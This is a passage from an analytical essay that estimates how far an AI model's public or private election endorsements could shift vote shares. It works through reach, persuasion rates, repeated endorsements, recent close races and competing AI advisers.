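An endorsement for county judge would probably reach only people who asked the assistant. People asked for help deciding much more often about judicial races than about others, so 5% of voters is a reasonable guess for reach. The Democratic Party's endorsement of an imaginary candidate had a rate of about 12% when his rival was also a Democrat and the party label could not distinguish them. The estimate is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.12, or 0.3 percentage points.

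A reach of 1% and the Oregon guides' rate of 6% give a gain of 0.03 points. The high estimate uses a reach of 10% and a rate of 50%, which gives 2.5 points. No study has measured a rate that high. But the 20% ceiling for a national race may not apply to voters who recognise neither name and ask an assistant to pick one, because they have little else to go on. The British voting advice application moved only 6.7% of undecided voters, but those voters were choosing between parties they already knew.

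Some of these voters would otherwise have left that part of the ballot blank, so each of them would add one vote to the margin instead of two.

Ballot measures often get more publicity than judicial races. If 30% of voters heard an assistant's verdict on a measure and the verdict persuaded them at the Oregon rate, the vote share would move by 0.9 points.

### The fourth endorsement of the same party

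Suppose the assistant has already endorsed three Democrats for president. In the earlier model of repeated endorsements, the first endorsement could persuade anyone who gave the Democrat at least a 33% chance of being the better candidate, while the fourth could persuade only those who started above 45%. If persuadable voters' starting estimates are spread evenly between 33% and 50%, the third endorsement persuades half as many voters as the first, and the fourth persuades 30% as many as the first.

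The persuasion rate would therefore fall from 3% to 1.5% for the third endorsement and 0.9% for the fourth. This decline is steep, but newspapers show a similar pattern. The *New York Times*, which nearly everyone expected to endorse Gore, moved about a fifth as many of its readers as a paper with no expected side would have.

News organisations would probably also give a familiar endorsement less attention. If the reach fell to 40%, which is also a guess, the third endorsement would add 0.3 points and the fourth 0.18. Applying the same 30% to the high rate of 20% gives a rate of 6% and a gain of 1.2 points. In the low estimate, the rate is 0.3% and 1% of the candidate's supporters leave, for a net loss of 0.14 points. Fewer supporters leave than in the first low estimate because, after three endorsements of Democrats, most people who distrust the assistant are Republicans.

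### The four cases compared

In every row, half of the people reached do not already support the endorsed side. The fourth case uses the fourth endorsement.

| Case | Estimate | Reach | Persuasion rate | Own supporters who leave | Change in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask, 2026 | Low | 0.15% | 2% | 0 | +0.0015 |
| | Middle | 3% | 5% | 0 | +0.075 |
| | High | 8% | 10% | 0 | +0.4 |
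| Public verdict | Low | 50% | 1% | 2% | −0.25 |
| | Middle | 50% | 3% | 0 | +0.75 |
| | High | 50% | 20% | 0 | +5 |
| Low-information race | Low | 1% | 6% | 0 | +0.03 |
| | Middle | 5% | 12% | 0 | +0.3 |
| | High | 10% | 50% | 0 | +2.5 |
| Fourth endorsement | Low | 40% | 0.3% | 1% | −0.14 |
| | Middle | 40% | 0.9% | 0 | +0.18 |
| | High | 40% | 6% | 0 | +1.2 |

Most of the low and high estimates combine extreme values for several inputs, so the true figure is more likely to lie well between them than near either one. Because several of the inputs are guesses, the ranges are not confidence intervals.

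Doubling either the reach or the persuasion rate doubles the gain, so the least precisely known input matters most. For a public verdict, that is the persuasion rate. The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input to the public verdict | Range tried | Change in vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion rate | 1% to 20% | 0.25 to 5 |
| Reach | 25% to 80% | 0.38 to 1.2 |
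| Own supporters who leave | 2% to none | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Share not already supporting the candidate | 40% to 60% | 0.6 to 0.9 |

If 3% of the candidate's own supporters left, the whole gain would disappear. For people who ask, reach matters more than the persuasion rate. Between 0.15% and 8% of adults might count as asking, so the middle estimate ranges from about 0.004 to 0.2 points. Varying the persuasion rate from 2% to 10% gives a narrower range, from 0.03 to 0.15 points. In a low-information race, reach and the persuasion rate matter about equally.

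Timing could matter almost as much. These estimates assume that voters hear the endorsement in the last week or two of the campaign. If they heard it a month earlier and two-thirds of the effect faded, as it did after the American chatbot conversations, a public verdict would add 0.25 points instead of 0.75.

### Real election margins

George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Of the states that decided the 2024 election, Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania most narrowly.

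Minnesota's 1st Congressional District had one of several close results in the 2026 midterms. State officials certified a Democratic lead of 322 votes before a recount (CBS News, *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*). The unofficial total was 326,179 votes (The Green Papers, *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority*). The recount cut the lead to 317 (Nir and Singer 2026, *Morning Digest*), and the recount result is expected to be certified on 8 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

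Mississippi had the narrowest Senate race as of the 12 November count, according to *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory* (Higham, 2026). Alaska's certified margin was 12,521 votes, according to *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified* (Gooding, 2026).

The last two columns of the table show the persuasion rate an endorsement of the loser would have needed to erase the winner's lead, assuming half the people it reached already supported the loser.

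| Contest | Lead in votes | Lead in points | Rate needed if 3% hear | Rate needed if 50% hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, president, 2000 | 537 | 0.009 | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| Minnesota 1st District, 2026 | 317 | 0.10 | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Mississippi, Senate, 2026 | 5,611 | 0.58 | 19% | 1.2% |
| Wisconsin, president, 2024 | 29,397 | 0.86 | 29% | 1.7% |
| Michigan, president, 2024 | 80,103 | 1.4 | 47% | 2.8% |
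| Pennsylvania, president, 2024 | 120,266 | 1.7 | 57% | 3.4% |
| Alaska, Senate, 2026 | 12,521 | 4.3 | impossible | 8.7% |

An endorsement heard only by the people who ask could have overcome the 317-vote lead in Minnesota. At the middle estimate, it would have switched about 245 votes and changed the margin by about 490. If the system had served only half of those people, the margin would have changed by about 245, too little to change the result.

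If an AI system had publicly endorsed Kamala Harris with a persuasion rate of 3%, she would have won Wisconsin and, barely, Michigan, but not Pennsylvania. She needed all three to win. At 3.5% she would have won the presidency, if the endorsement had worked equally well in each state. The evidence is not precise enough to distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 3.5%.

A large lead in votes can be small in percentage terms. Florida's attorney general won by 151,877 votes in 2026, which was only 1.85 points, according to The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*. A few votes can decide a very small contest. Recounts found that four members of New Hampshire's House of Representatives had won by a single vote, according to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026). In a contest with 4,000 voters, an AI endorsement would switch 12 votes under the middle estimate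 for a low-information race.

Looking only at races that turned out to be close exaggerates an endorser's power, because nobody knows beforehand which races those will be. Suppose a forecast shows an even race, and the final margin typically differs from the forecast by about 4 points (one standard deviation). Changing the margin by 1.5 points, the middle estimate for a public verdict, would then change the winner about 15% of the time. Changing it by 0.15 points, the middle estimate for people who ask, would do so about 1.5% of the time.

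### One adviser or several

Newspaper endorsements partly cancel out because papers back different candidates. Knight and Chiang calculated that in 2000, Gore's vote share among newspaper readers would have been about 2.2 points higher if every paper had endorsed him and 2.6 points lower if every paper had endorsed Bush. Among all voters, including those who read no newspaper, the gap between the two outcomes would have been about 4 points. A single AI system that advised as many people as all those papers combined, and influenced them as much, could produce either outcome.

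When everyone uses the same adviser, there is also no other adviser to offset its mistakes. Suppose an adviser picks the better candidate 75% of the time. If everyone uses it, its influence favours the worse candidate in a quarter of elections. If voters are divided equally among eleven such advisers whose mistakes are independent, most of the advisers favour the worse candidate in only about 3% of elections. But AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so several systems could easily make the same mistake, and competition between companies would then provide much less protection.

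Rival systems that endorsed opposite sides would partly cancel out, depending on who heard them. Among adults, 44% use ChatGPT and 8% use Grok. Suppose that ChatGPT endorsed the Democrat and Grok the Republican, and that each persuaded 3% of its users who did not already agree. The Democrat would gain 0.66 points from ChatGPT and lose 0.12 to Grok, for a net gain of 0.54. This estimate ignores people who use both and assumes that both audiences are evenly divided. If most of Grok's users already supported the Republican, its endorsement would offset even less of ChatGPT's effect.

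Opposing endorsements would cancel more completely among people who heard both in the news. If a voter thought the two systems equally reliable, one endorsement would triple her odds on the Democrat and the other would divide them by three, leaving them unchanged. One large rival system could therefore remove most of a public endorsement's effect on people who only saw the headlines, even if few of them used the rival.

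### Opponents, reasons and unusual trust

The opposing campaign would respond. If its attacks on the assistant reduced the persuasion rate by 28%, the public verdict would add 0.54 points instead of 0.75. The strongest warning about ChatGPT's bias reduced its persuasiveness on economic questions by that much, and the reduction would probably be larger for a choice between candidates. An endorsement could also help the opponent raise money, as Trump's did in 2018.

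Publishing the reasons would probably help the endorsed candidate. If news reports of the assistant's main arguments raised the persuasion rate from 3% to 5%, the gain would be 1.25 points. Reasons should also reduce backlash. In 20 persuasion experiments, Coppock (2016) found no group that moved away from the information it received, whether he divided participants by demographics, earlier opinions or both. In most cases the changes in attitude lasted at least 10 days. But these experiments gave people information rather than a bare endorsement.

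If voters trusted an AI system far more than any past endorser, even the high estimates would be too low. In the earlier mayoral example, a neutral source that was right 75% of the time could not win over a committed Hale supporter. One she thought was right 95% of the time would raise her belief in Ruiz from 0.1 to 0.68 and win her vote. If 80% of voters heard an endorsement from a source this trusted, and it persuaded 40% of those who disagreed, the vote share would move by 16 points.

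Better answers to factual questions would not earn that much trust on their own, because the Hale supporter would also have to be more than 90% sure that the assistant shared her interests.
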